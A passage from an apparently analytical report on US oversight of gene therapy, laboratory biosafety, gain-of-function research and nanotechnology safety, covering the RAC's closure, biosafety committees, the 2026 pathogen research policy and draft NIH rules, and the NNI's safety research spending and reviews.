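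These totals are a poor measure of how much public debate the government lost. Most of the NIH committees on Abrams's list judged grant applications in private. Some closures were mergers. The Department of Energy, for example, replaced six specialist committees with one general one. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of the NIH's science policy office, criticises the cuts but agrees that agencies should regularly check whether each committee still serves a purpose.

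In a statement quoted by NPR, the White House called the committees it had dissolved "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but it did not explain why it had chosen particular ones. That description poorly fits a committee that had no chance to prove itself, such as one on long COVID that the government ended before its first meeting.

Changes at the FDA matter most for gene therapy because the FDA now has the main authority over trials. Its advisory committees met on 41 days in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The decline began before the Trump administration. The agency consulted these committees on 55 per cent of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021. The FDA has also started to convene "expert panels" that do not follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. At one, on hormone treatment for the menopause, the public could not testify and the FDA published no background papers or statements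 of the panellists' conflicts of interest. The NIH had justified ending the RAC's reviews partly by pointing to the FDA, which now holds fewer of its discussions in public.

Some scientists have formed unofficial replacements. Former members of the census advisory committee still publish recommendations, and autism researchers have set up a rival to the government's remade panel. Such groups can keep experts working together and criticise policy, but they are even easier for officials to ignore than a chartered committee, and they have no right to see an agency's data.

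### Had the RAC finished its work?

Wilson, who led the trial in which Gelsinger died, titled a 2018 article "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done". In 2012 Xandra Breakefield, then president of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, had asked the NIH to refocus the committee. Cargill notes their positions, since both came from the field that the RAC reviewed. Their interest in lighter oversight is a reason for caution, but they may still be right. By December 2025 the FDA had approved dozens of cell and gene therapies. For a trial using a familiar virus to deliver a familiar type of gene, a second national review would probably have found little that the FDA had missed.

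Cargill, a bioethicist at Albany Medical College, was more concerned about the future. She argues that the 2019 changes removed national guidance, monitoring and review all at once, and she examines the effect on xenotransplantation, the transfer of animal organs or tissue into people. An animal virus could pass from a patient to family members or carers who never agreed to take part in a trial. The FDA has issued guidance on xenotransplantation, but it has no authority to settle questions about values, such as how much risk to these people is acceptable. Cargill judges that the subject met NExTRAC's criteria for discussion, but the committee never took it up. She recommends a standing national review.

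In a reply, Gostin and his co-authors defend NExTRAC on this point. The committee had named xenotransplantation as a possible subject at its first meeting. It had also warned that its criteria would cover more technologies than it could handle, so a technology that met them might still not be discussed. The committee might have reached xenotransplantation later if the NIH had not closed it. This explains the omission, but it also supports Cargill's complaint that the NIH had replaced the RAC with something too small for the task. NExTRAC met about twice a year and had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff under its 2023 charter, so it could not have covered all of biomedical technology.

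The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Since 2014, Gostin has defended the move away from reviewing every gene therapy protocol, but he and at least one co-author want either a reformed NExTRAC or a new body. It would include scientists, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public, have enough money and work continuously. They argue that an advisory forum is unlikely to slow regulators, because no trial has to wait for it. They doubt the money will be available soon.

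That same feature also made NExTRAC easy to close. When the RAC survived Varmus's proposal in 1996, it was reviewing trials and had a public following. No investigator needed anything from NExTRAC, and its closure left no trial without a reviewer. The local committees still have to assess new kinds of research, and Gostin agrees with Cargill that they have limited capacity to handle the ethical questions.

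## Local biosafety committees and the 2026 plan to replace the NIH Guidelines

After the NIH stopped reviewing gene therapy trials in 2019, nearly all review of recombinant DNA work in the United States fell to institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), local bodies that grew out of the 1976 rules. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that these committees were once the first defence against accidents and are now also the last, because they can no longer refer difficult experiments to the RAC.

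### What a committee does

The NIH Guidelines require a committee to have at least five members, who together can judge the risks of recombinant DNA work. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. If researchers use either of the two highest containment levels, or grow more than ten litres of a culture, the committee must also include a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and investigates accidents.

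The institution registers its committee with the NIH and updates the membership list every year. In a table explaining its reform plans, NIH (2026) lists the main duties under the current rules. The committee must approve every trial that puts recombinant DNA into people before the trial begins. It must also approve many laboratory experiments in advance, but researchers need only notify it of others, including some work with modified plants. It can't delegate approval to one or two members, and it needs the NIH's permission to lower the containment level for any project.

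The deadline for reporting an accident depends on the containment level, now numbered BL1 to BL4 instead of P1 to P4. According to the NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, institutions have 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. They must report immediately if someone in a BL2 laboratory has an overt exposure, such as a jab from a needle carrying an engineered virus. At BL3 and BL4, they must also report potential exposures immediately.

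The NIH Guidelines cover experiments that involve recombinant DNA, whether or not they are dangerous. Granted AI (2026), a company that blogs about research grants, points out that the Guidelines apply to a laboratory using a plasmid to make a harmless fluorescent protein, but not to one growing a natural pathogen without any genetic engineering. Institutions have filled this gap by having their committees review work with natural pathogens as well. Granted AI says this practice is so common that most researchers think federal law requires it.

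The practice is good evidence that institutions do more than the minimum, but it is probably less complete than the company suggests. In March, ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety officers, asked the NIH to extend its rules to natural pathogens and toxins because of possible gaps in oversight.

### Laboratories that need no committee

A company or institute that takes no federal money for genetic engineering needs no committee and can write its own safety rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory biosafety carries enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Hammond adds that, at least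 in theory, laboratories in this programme must also follow the NIH Guidelines.

Critics of the gap in oversight of privately funded research cite the case of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists thought was extinct in the wild. Researchers in Canada rebuilt the virus with private money. The United States has no national register of privately funded experiments, so its government might not learn of similar domestic work until someone published the results.

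### How well the committees perform

Institutions reported 128 containment breaches involving recombinant DNA to the NIH between 2004 and 2017, or about nine a year, according to an analysis by Lynn Klotz that Hammond cites. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the laboratories did. It also leaves out any unreported breaches, so a careful institution that reports everything would look worse than a careless one that reports nothing.

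In 2008 Hammond and Race published an evaluation of the committees at high-containment laboratories. Hammond cites it as one reason to doubt that the committees were open and worked properly. He also mentions committees that didn't meet for years while their institutions carried out federally funded recombinant DNA research, some of it on dangerous pathogens. These cases show that the NIH didn't always stop research when a committee was inactive, but they don't show how often this happened.

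Hammond writes that in more than 40 years the NIH never ended an institution's recombinant DNA funding for breaking the Guidelines, and never penalised one for failing to report an accident. Fredrickson did restrict Martin Cline's grants in the early 1980s, but that penalty fell on one researcher. The threat of losing funding seems to have worked in the 1970s without being carried out, when researchers did not yet know what the NIH would do. It is less credible now that institutions have seen serious breaches go unpunished for four decades. Cutting off a university's funding may also be too severe a penalty to use, because it would hurt many researchers who had done nothing wrong.

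Hammond objects to the membership too. Most members are professors at the institution whose work they review, and he says the "public" members are often its retired bioscience professors, who are unlikely to challenge former colleagues. ABSA, by contrast, told the NIH that restrictions on how far away community members may live, and on perceived conflicts of interest, leave too few people who are both eligible and willing. Both complaints may be accurate, since a retired professor is likely to live nearby, understand the work and have time for meetings.

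Biosafety officers are more sympathetic to the committees than Hammond is, but they don't claim they all work well. ABSA wants the committees to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that review research on people and animals. It also published anonymous comments from its surveys of people in the field. One respondent described "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, and wanted the NIH to consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants. Nine others endorsed that comment. Another respondent noticed that biosafety officers taking part in the NIH's consultation nearly always spoke for themselves rather than for their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders weren't paying attention.

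### Closed review of pandemic pathogens

One type of research remained subject to national review after the RAC ended. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a policy, known as P3CO, for reviewing federal funding proposals for research that might make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly in humans, and so more likely to cause a pandemic. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) links the policy to the H5N1 bird flu experiments and to later incidents that raised doubts about laboratory safety.

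Only federal officials sat on the P3CO committee, which reviewed the research that could do the most harm to the public. By 2020 the government had not published the members' names, and Hammond doubted that it would ever release their methods, the proposals they considered or their decisions. The RAC, by contrast, had debated mostly in public, even when a trial's main risk was to the patient.

Withholding parts of a proposal was reasonable, because a detailed plan for making a flu virus spread more easily could help somebody misuse it. But that risk doesn't explain why the public couldn't know who was judging the proposal.

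### The May 2025 order and the policy that followed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the NIH and other agencies to suspend funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research could make a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or evade the immune system. The order also led to a new policy on it. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, puts the number of projects paused in 2025 at 40. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

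The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It replaces the P3CO framework and a broader policy from 2024. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that might have such an outcome, but with a lower likelihood, must go through a review:

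1. The researcher states in writing whether the project could fall under the policy.
2. If it could, the researcher and a local group of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits. They also write a plan to keep the project from turning into banned research.
3. A single national review body examines the plan and sends the funding agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
4. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the local group checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

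The system depends heavily on the researcher's answer in the first step, so the national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A false answer can end the institution's current federal research funding and bar it from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy also has a means of enforcement that the NIH Guidelines lack. Institutions must confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover money obtained through false statements. Punishment would depend less on a funding agency's willingness to act against its own grantees.

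The new body will be more open than the P3CO committee but less open than the RAC. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. The policy does not require it to meet in public. The policy calls the body independent, but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and it can only make recommendations to them.

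Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The wording supports Lipsitch's concern, because a project falls under the ban only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether an experiment on drug-resistant tuberculosis meets that test.

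Like the 1976 rules, the policy is mandatory only for institutions that take federal money. Others are "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and according to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop such research everywhere. The policy does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, though the White House will set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

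### From minutes on request to minutes online

Local committees also became more open in 2025. Institutions must now publish online the minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025. Previously they only had to provide minutes to people who asked. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, reports that keeping track of risky research under the old rule would have meant sending requests to hundreds of institutions every few months, and that some institutions stonewalled.

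Posted minutes make it much easier to spot a committee that never meets. They are less useful for judging how carefully a committee reviewed an experiment, because the committee writes them and the institution may redact them.

That September the NIH director announced a larger reform. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, Bhattacharya (2025) argued that the Guidelines missed risks unrelated to recombinant DNA and that some common recombinant techniques no longer needed so much oversight. He also wanted to strengthen the local committees.

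### The draft policy of August 2026

The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. The policy would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural pathogens that infect people, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), or genetically modified organisms other than plants.

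Suppose a university laboratory uses a charity's money to study natural salmonella. The current Guidelines don't apply, because the work involves no recombinant DNA. Under the draft, the laboratory would need approval before starting if its university received NIH funding for anything. A company without NIH funding could still do the same work with no committee.

The draft would also narrow the rules by excluding modified plants, plant diseases that don't affect people, and releases outside the laboratory. In an earlier consultation, recorded in the NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), members of the American Society for Microbiology disagreed about plants. Some thought local biosafety committees should not review non-medical plant research, while others warned that dropping it would leave nobody to review work that doesn't need a permit from the Department of Agriculture.

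#### Four-year assurances

An institution would give the NIH a written assurance that it will comply, instead of registering its committee and updating the list of members every year. The assurance would name the people responsible and link to the institution's safety procedures, current committee members, minutes and incident reports. The NIH would have to approve the assurance before any covered research could take place, and approval would last up to four years.

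This could address part of Hammond's complaint about enforcement. The NIH could restrict or withdraw an institution's assurance without first ending any grants, and withdrawal would stop the institution's covered research. It could also attach extra conditions to a grant. These penalties are easier to use than cutting off all funding, but the NIH would still be enforcing rules at institutions whose research it pays for.

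#### Three levels of approval

The draft matches the level of review to the risk. It keeps the four existing risk groups for microbes, from group 1, which doesn't cause disease in healthy adults, to group 4, which causes severe disease that doctors usually can't treat.

| Who must approve the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| The NIH and the local committee | New or emerging pathogens with no recommended containment level; first requests to lower containment for microbes in groups 3 and 4 |
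| The local committee | Natural pathogens in groups 3 and 4; prions; trials of products that can replicate in the patient |
| One committee member or a small subgroup | Natural pathogens in group 2; modified microbes from group 1; well-understood cell lines |

A member or subgroup could always refer a project to the full committee, which would hear of every approval. Approvals would last at most three years. The committee could lower containment for group 2 microbes on its own, and for more dangerous microbes if the NIH had already approved the same change.

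The highest level brings back some national review, but not the RAC's public debate. The NIH would publish its decisions to allow lower containment, but the draft doesn't provide for an outside committee to discuss them first. Local meetings could also stay closed, since the draft only encourages institutions to open them.

#### Public incident reports

Institutions would have to notify the NIH of certain events within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them. These would include any confirmed or suspected infection from laboratory work, any release that could endanger the community, all incidents at the two highest containment levels, BL2 exposures that needed specific medical treatment, and violations such as working without approval. A full report would be due within 30 days.

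The institution would then post the report on its website, along with the NIH's final response, and keep both there for at least five years. It would also have to post reports of lesser incidents that only the local committee reviews. At present, people can get incident reports through a freedom of information request. The NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) asks institutions to use lay language as far as possible. The NIH would also publish an annual summary so that people could see trends.

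Publicity may make people less willing to report, as it seems to have done with deaths in gene therapy trials. To address this, the draft proposes a separate national data centre to which institutions could send confidential reports of near misses. The NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. Treating near misses separately is sensible, because they can reveal a faulty procedure before it hurts anyone, and few institutions would volunteer one if it might cost them a grant. The institution with the most to lose from publicity would still be responsible for reporting serious accidents.

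### What people wanted from the reform

Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. The NIH doesn't appear to have issued a final policy or published the comments since then, so the Guidelines remain in force. If the NIH adopts the draft, the new policy will take effect six months after the final version is published.

The clearest record of opinion therefore dates from before August. By then the NIH had held six regional listening sessions, met professional groups and received more than 200 comments. ABSA got much of what it had asked for, including wider coverage, quicker review of low-risk work and fewer reports to the NIH about trivial exposures. It had also asked for a realistic timetable and enough resources, and a six-month start may not satisfy institutions whose committees would have many more projects to review. According to the NIH's *APHL summary* (2026), public health laboratories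 had similar concerns about resources and also worried about overlap with other agencies' rules.

People disagreed most about how far to trust local judgement. Some microbiologists wanted institutional biosafety officers to make certain decisions that now need NIH approval. The campaign group Biosafety Now emphasised outside control. Its representatives wanted the policy to apply universally, involve the public and become law, according to the NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026).

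ABSA, the biosafety professionals' association, also supported the campaigners' call for universal coverage. It wanted one framework for assessing biological risks, regardless of who funds the work. The NIH could not have granted that request unless Congress passed a new law.

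## The committees that coordinate US nanotechnology

The committees that coordinate American nanotechnology bring together officials from agencies that have money or legal powers, and publish plans that those agencies may or may not follow. Unlike the NIH, the committees have no grants to withhold.

### How the committees were set up

Federal science agencies began discussing nanotechnology informally in the mid-1990s. They formed a working group in September 1998, and six months later its members proposed a half-billion-dollar national programme. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells in size, according to the National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered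 Nanomaterials* (2012). Congress approved the first funding that November.

Each agency decides how much of its own money to spend on nanotechnology, and the NNI's budget is only the sum of those amounts. The National Academies conclude that the NNI therefore has no authority over funding.

The Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology (NSET) subcommittee has run the initiative since August 2000. It belongs to the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy. NSET began with eight member agencies and had more than 25 by 2008. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, set up in January 2001, organises its meetings, holds workshops and prepares its reports.

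Clayton Teague, the coordination office's director, called the first meeting of NEHI, the working group on environmental and health implications, in August 2003. NSET gave it a charter in 2005, and by 2008 it had members from 18 agencies, with co-chairs from the FDA and the EPA. The charter made NEHI responsible for improving the exchange of information, helping develop guidance on safe handling, supporting ways of setting research priorities and encouraging common standards, but gave it no authority to require an agency to do any of the research.

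### What the 2003 Act required

Congress gave the programme a legal basis in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The act required the president to ensure American leadership in nanotechnology, strengthen industry and speed up commercial use. The programme also had to ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns were considered, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

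The act gave the National Science and Technology Council several duties:

- It had to write a strategic plan within a year and update it every three years.
- It had to propose a coordinated budget to the White House budget office.
- It had to find research areas that the agencies were neglecting and "address" them.
- It had to report every year to Congress on each agency's spending, with a separate figure for work on societal concerns.

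Congress authorised $809.8 million for 2005, divided among five agencies, including $5.5 million for the EPA. It did not give the council a fund for the neglected research.

The act also provided for two outside checks. The National Academies would review the programme every three years, including how well it considered societal concerns. An advisory panel, drawn mainly from universities and industry, would report at least every two years. Congress exempted the panel from the two-year expiry rule for advisory committees, so it was more secure than the RAC had been.

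The president could create this panel or give the job to an existing body. In 2004 President Bush gave the job to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the outside experts who advise the White House on all areas of science. This avoided creating another committee, but PCAST had to divide its attention between nanotechnology and every other subject it covered.

### From 75 research needs to a strategy

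In 2006 NEHI published its first list of research needs, which had 75 items in five categories: measurement, human health, the environment, surveillance of health and the environment, and ways of managing risk. In 2007 it reduced the list to 25, five in each category. These included measuring workers' exposure and finding ways to detect nanomaterials in the body, the environment and the workplace.

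NEHI shortened the list by folding all the original research needs into broader ones, officials explained in the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009). This grouped the research more neatly, but NEHI had not told agencies which research they could leave undone.

The February 2008 strategy added rough timetables and named a lead agency for each category. It also compared the 25 needs with 246 projects the government funded in 2006 to find gaps in the research.

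### The National Academies' review

The coordination office asked the National Academies, which then published their reports under the name of the National Research Council, to assess the strategy. An advance copy of the assessment became public on 10 December 2008, and the final version followed in February 2009. The early release was probably deliberate, because *Panel blasts federal nanotech risk research strategy* (2008) reports that the committee issued the advance copy, and the coordination office mentions a briefing that day. Schmidt (2009), in *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, instead says that someone leaked it to the press.

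The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* chapter concludes that the document was not really a strategy. It did not set clear goals, estimate what the research would cost, provide a way to measure progress or make anyone responsible if it failed. Many of the 246 projects concerned basic science or new applications, so counting them made the gaps in safety research look smaller than they were. The reviewers also questioned some of the timing. For example, NEHI had called better ways of measuring a particle's surface area critical but put off research on alternative methods for ten years.

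Consumer, labour and industry representatives had made similar complaints at a public meeting in May 2008. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union compared the document to a laundry list. William Kojola of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, thought officials had cobbled together existing projects. Terry Medley of the chemical company DuPont pointed out that the plan did not specify who could change it. These groups often disagree about regulation, so their shared criticisms make it hard to dismiss the review as hostility to nanotechnology.

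The reviewers did credit NEHI's officials, who came from 18 agencies, with agreeing on a common description of the problem and probably avoiding some duplication. Many of these officials also decided which research proposals to fund. Altaf Carim, a programme manager at the Department of Energy, told the reviewers that agencies had cited the strategy when inviting proposals and that researchers had responded.

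The reviewers blamed the interagency structure for many of the gaps. No agency could set another's research agenda, so NEHI's product could be "little more than a compilation of individual agency agendas". Agencies also tended to ask what they could do with their existing capabilities rather than what research was needed.

### The government's reply

The coordination office answered the advance copy on 5 January 2009 with an 18-page list of objections. It argued that NEHI had never intended to write an implementation plan. Congress gave money and authority to individual agencies, so detailed plans and deadlines belonged with them.

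The reply was right about several facts. It showed that NEHI's 2006 report had discussed the state of the science, although the reviewers could still have judged that discussion inadequate. It also disputed their claim that the strategy had "essentially no stakeholder input" from outside government. NEHI had held a public meeting in January 2007, taken written comments and received a list of research needs from the chemical and semiconductor industries. The final review kept the phrase but acknowledged that the public had commented on the earlier documents.

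The coordination office also caught an exaggeration in the advance copy, which implied that officials had counted hundreds of millions of dollars of microscope research as safety spending. The 2006 total for all instruments and measurement was $26.6 million.

The reply was much weaker on responsibility. It named the director of the White House science office as the person ultimately accountable for safety research on nanomaterials. But that official was equally accountable for all other federal research and could hardly follow 25 research needs in one small field. The reply also left plans and deadlines to the agencies, and so conceded the reviewers' main point that nobody had a plan for the whole government.

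Schmidt reports that the National Academies corrected technical errors in the final version but kept their overall conclusions. This was reasonable because the errors did not affect the criticism about goals, costs and responsibility.

### How much went to safety research

Agencies spent an officially estimated $58.6 million on environmental, health and safety research in fiscal 2008, about 4 per cent of the NNI's $1,491.2 million. Critics had argued for years that such figures overstated the spending, though the recounts below cover other years.

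The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group backed by the Pew Charitable Trusts, published the lowest estimates. The project's science adviser, Andrew Maynard, reported in a July 2006 document posted by Pew that only 1 per cent of the NNI's 2005 budget had paid for research "highly relevant" to risk. Teague put the official total for 2005 at $35 million, according to Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money*. Maynard objected that the government had not published details of the research behind its figures.

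The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies then counted the 2006 spending again and, in *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, accused the government of substantially inflating its figures.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also examined the 2006 projects. Five agencies had listed 119 of them as safety research, but GAO found that 22 of these were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of the 22 explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect other hazards. GAO blamed a reporting system that had no suitable category for this work and gave agencies too little guidance.

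| Fiscal year | Official safety spending | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $34.8 million | Maynard: $11 million highly relevant to risk |
| 2006 | $37.7 million | Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies: $13 million highly relevant to risk |
| 2006 | $37.7 million | GAO: about 20 per cent of the money misclassified |
| 2010 | About $90 million | GAO: 18 per cent of the projects it reviewed not clearly about risk |

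NEHI's own strategy gave a still larger figure for 2006, $68 million for 246 projects, because it included work on instruments and medical applications that the annual budget report left out. Estimates for that year therefore ranged from $13 million to $68 million.

The coordination office defended counting some medical research as safety research. It said it had included only a small part of many of these projects' budgets, for work such as toxicity testing, and that the FDA would not approve a nanoscale drug without safety data. This is a fair reason to count the tests, but testing a drug in patients may reveal little about what happens when a factory worker inhales a different particle.

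GAO's estimate is probably the most useful for 2006. It implies that about $30 million went to risk research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies applied a stricter test and was campaigning for more safety research, while the coordination office was defending its own record.

These totals don't show whether the government spent enough. In 2005, the campaign group Environmental Defense had proposed spending at least $100 million a year. NEHI's strategy did not estimate the cost of its 25 needs, but it warned against sacrificing basic science to fill gaps in the research that regulators needed. Sally Tinkle, a co-chair of NSET, told Schmidt that agencies had no money set aside for nanotoxicology and had to "fund what they can under flat budgets".

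### Did coordination help?

The main evidence for coordination is the growth in safety spending that followed. Official safety spending rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010, and the president requested $123.5 million for 2012. Safety's share of the NNI budget grew from about 3 per cent in 2006 to 5 per cent in 2010. GAO still found misclassified projects in 2010, but they seem to have been about as common as in 2006, so most of the growth was probably real.

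The strategy also improved. In late 2010 NEHI published a draft of its 2011 strategy, which drew on workshops, public consultation and the National Academies' criticisms. A new National Research Council committee found that the draft partly met the need for an overall strategy. The draft contained principles for deciding which nanomaterials to study first, making results reliable and matching research to the needs of risk assessment, and it proposed ways to support NEHI in carrying out the plan.

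The draft still did not assign specific tasks to each agency. The committee found little progress on some questions, such as what happens when people swallow nanomaterials. Researchers kept studying simple materials such as metal oxides while companies moved on to more complicated ones. Regulators still lacked the information they needed. Maynard sat on this committee, so its judgement was not entirely independent of the earlier critics.

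Coordination was only one possible cause of the higher spending. From 2004 the White House science and budget offices told agencies to give safety research high priority. Agencies had more reason to follow these instructions than NEHI's, because the budget office helps decide each agency's budget request. Scientists and campaigners were also calling for more research. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published an influential report on the uncertain risks of manufactured nanoparticles. Papers on the subject worldwide rose from 179 in 2005 to 791 in 2009, so interest was growing well beyond the American agencies.

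NEHI probably helped agencies spend the extra money more sensibly, since its members included people who chose research projects. There is less reason to think it caused the increase. Outside reviewers deserve much of the credit for the better strategy. Officials at first disputed many of their criticisms, but NEHI answered them in its next draft.

### Can a promoter also oversee?

The 2003 Act put one programme in charge of both American competitiveness and responsible development. The National Academies warned in 2009 that people might see these two roles as a conflict of interest. They cited the strategy's statement that diverting money from basic research to meet regulators' needs would "undercut" the whole initiative.

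The reviewers recommended considering the example of nuclear power. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both developed and regulated it. Congress then gave oversight to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to what became the Department of Energy. A 2008 bill would have taken a smaller step by making one authority within the NNI responsible for safety research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, bills to amend and renew the 2003 Act failed in three Congresses between 2007 and 2014.

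The reviewers had called the choice between safety and development a "false dichotomy" but still wanted separate lines of responsibility. The coordination office accused them of contradicting themselves, but both positions can be right. Over many years, safety research can help an industry by preventing accidents and reassuring customers. In any one year, though, it competes with other research for money, and an official whose job is to keep the country ahead has a reason to put it second.

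The nuclear comparison is less exact than the reviewers suggested. The Atomic Energy Commission had regulated the industry it promoted, whereas NSET and NEHI licensed nothing, and agencies such as the EPA and the FDA kept the power to regulate nanomaterials. The conflict could distort how much safety research the government funded, but NEHI had no power to approve a dangerous product.

The NIH's experience also suggests that an agency can oversee a field it promotes, since it used its grants to impose strict rules on recombinant DNA research while promoting it. NEHI's lack of power was therefore probably a bigger problem than the NNI's mixed purposes. A separate safety office without a budget would still have had to persuade the same agencies to pay.

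### Fewer outside checks

PCAST now thinks the nanotechnology programme needs less supervision. In *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), it advised the president to work with Congress to end the 2003 Act or revise it substantially. It suggested, for example, dropping the required reviews, which can cost $1.5–2 million each, and the annual budget report. NSET would continue to coordinate the agencies.

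PCAST reasoned that nanotechnology had matured and that researchers in many disciplines now used it routinely. The White House's *PCAST Releases Report Outlining Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) presented the advice as a sign of the programme's success. Maturity and wide use are sensible reasons to stop promoting nanotechnology as a separate field, but weaker reasons to stop checking on safety, because wider use exposes more people to the materials.

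Three of the four PCAST members who prepared the report worked in industry, at the chip makers Nvidia and AMD and the manufacturer 3M. None of the report's three recommendations concerned safety. The report said that research had informed standards for protecting workers and consumers, but for this it cited only the National Academies' 2009 review, which had found the government's safety strategy inadequate.

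The required reviews had already become narrower, with recent ones each examining one part of the programme. A 2017 law also reduced their frequency to once every four years. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* concentrated on infrastructure, meaning the laboratories, instruments and staff that researchers share. It came out on 20 May 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, *NASEM Releases Quadrennial Review of NNI, Recommends Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure*, 2025). Its six main recommendations included a public map of facilities and money for researchers to travel to them. It called on Congress to renew the NNI as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

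The 2025 review noted that no single agency or scientific discipline would fight for nanotechnology's share of federal money. Safety research also lacks such an advocate, a weakness the 2009 reviewers had seen in NEHI. Ending the reviews would save little money, but keeping them will do little for safety unless the government again asks reviewers to examine safety.

### The 2026 budget request

Congress had not ended the act's reporting duty by April 2026, when the government published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The figures show what the president requested in May 2025, and Congress decides what agencies receive.

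| | 2024, actual | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|
| All NNI spending | $2,248.3 million | $1,449.1 million |
| Responsible development | $53.9 million | $15.5 million |
| Responsible development's share | 2.4 per cent | 1.1 per cent |

The budget request would cut funding for responsible development by about 71 per cent, twice the percentage cut to the programme as a whole. The category also covers ethical and social questions, so it is broader than the safety category that received $58.6 million in 2008. Some agencies do related work without reporting it in this category, but that does not explain most of the fall. The NIH's contribution would drop from $19.1 million to $8.2 million and the National Science Foundation's from $13.5 million to $3.2 million.

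The supplement justifies research on safety and ethics partly by arguing that it builds public confidence and regulatory certainty, "which speeds laboratory discoveries to market". Much of the current work concerns particles produced unintentionally, such as tiny fragments of plastic, emissions from 3D printers and wildfire smoke. Scientists can study these with instruments and methods developed for engineered nanomaterials.

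NEHI still exists. The supplement lists it among the groups through which agencies coordinate their work, and many of its members are helping to make federal safety data easier to share and combine. Its exemption from the two-year renewal rule may have helped it outlast many public advisory committees. But it depends on its members' budgets. The 2026 budget request would end nanotechnology funding at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies hazards to workers and spent $10.5 million on this research in 2024. PCAST said in 2005 that workplace hazards should come first.

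## Voluntary reporting and laboratory safety in nanotechnology

NEHI could encourage federal agencies to study the risks of nanomaterials, but it had no power over the companies and laboratories that handled them. Regulators in Britain and the United States did have such powers, but they began by asking companies to volunteer information.

### Britain's scheme, 2006–2008

Britain's environment department, Defra, had too little evidence about the risks of nanomaterials to tell whether existing controls covered them or what other controls it might need (Defra, 2006). In September 2006 it invited companies and researchers to tell the government about the engineered nanomaterials they were working with. The environmental news site edie, in *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem*, doubted that organisations would share research that had cost them a lot of money.

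By October 2007 Defra had received only nine submissions to its voluntary reporting scheme, seven from industry and two from universities. A government advisory committee had concluded that summer that Defra needed better guidance documents to attract more participants and more useful data (Bergeson 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). Defra promised to revise the guidance, but the total was still nine in May 2008. By then Defra was helping to pay for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies and researchers in the field (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

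The scheme had received 11 submissions when it ended in September 2008, according to CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009). Poor guidance may have discouraged some companies, but it can't easily explain so few submissions in two years.

### The EPA's stewardship programme

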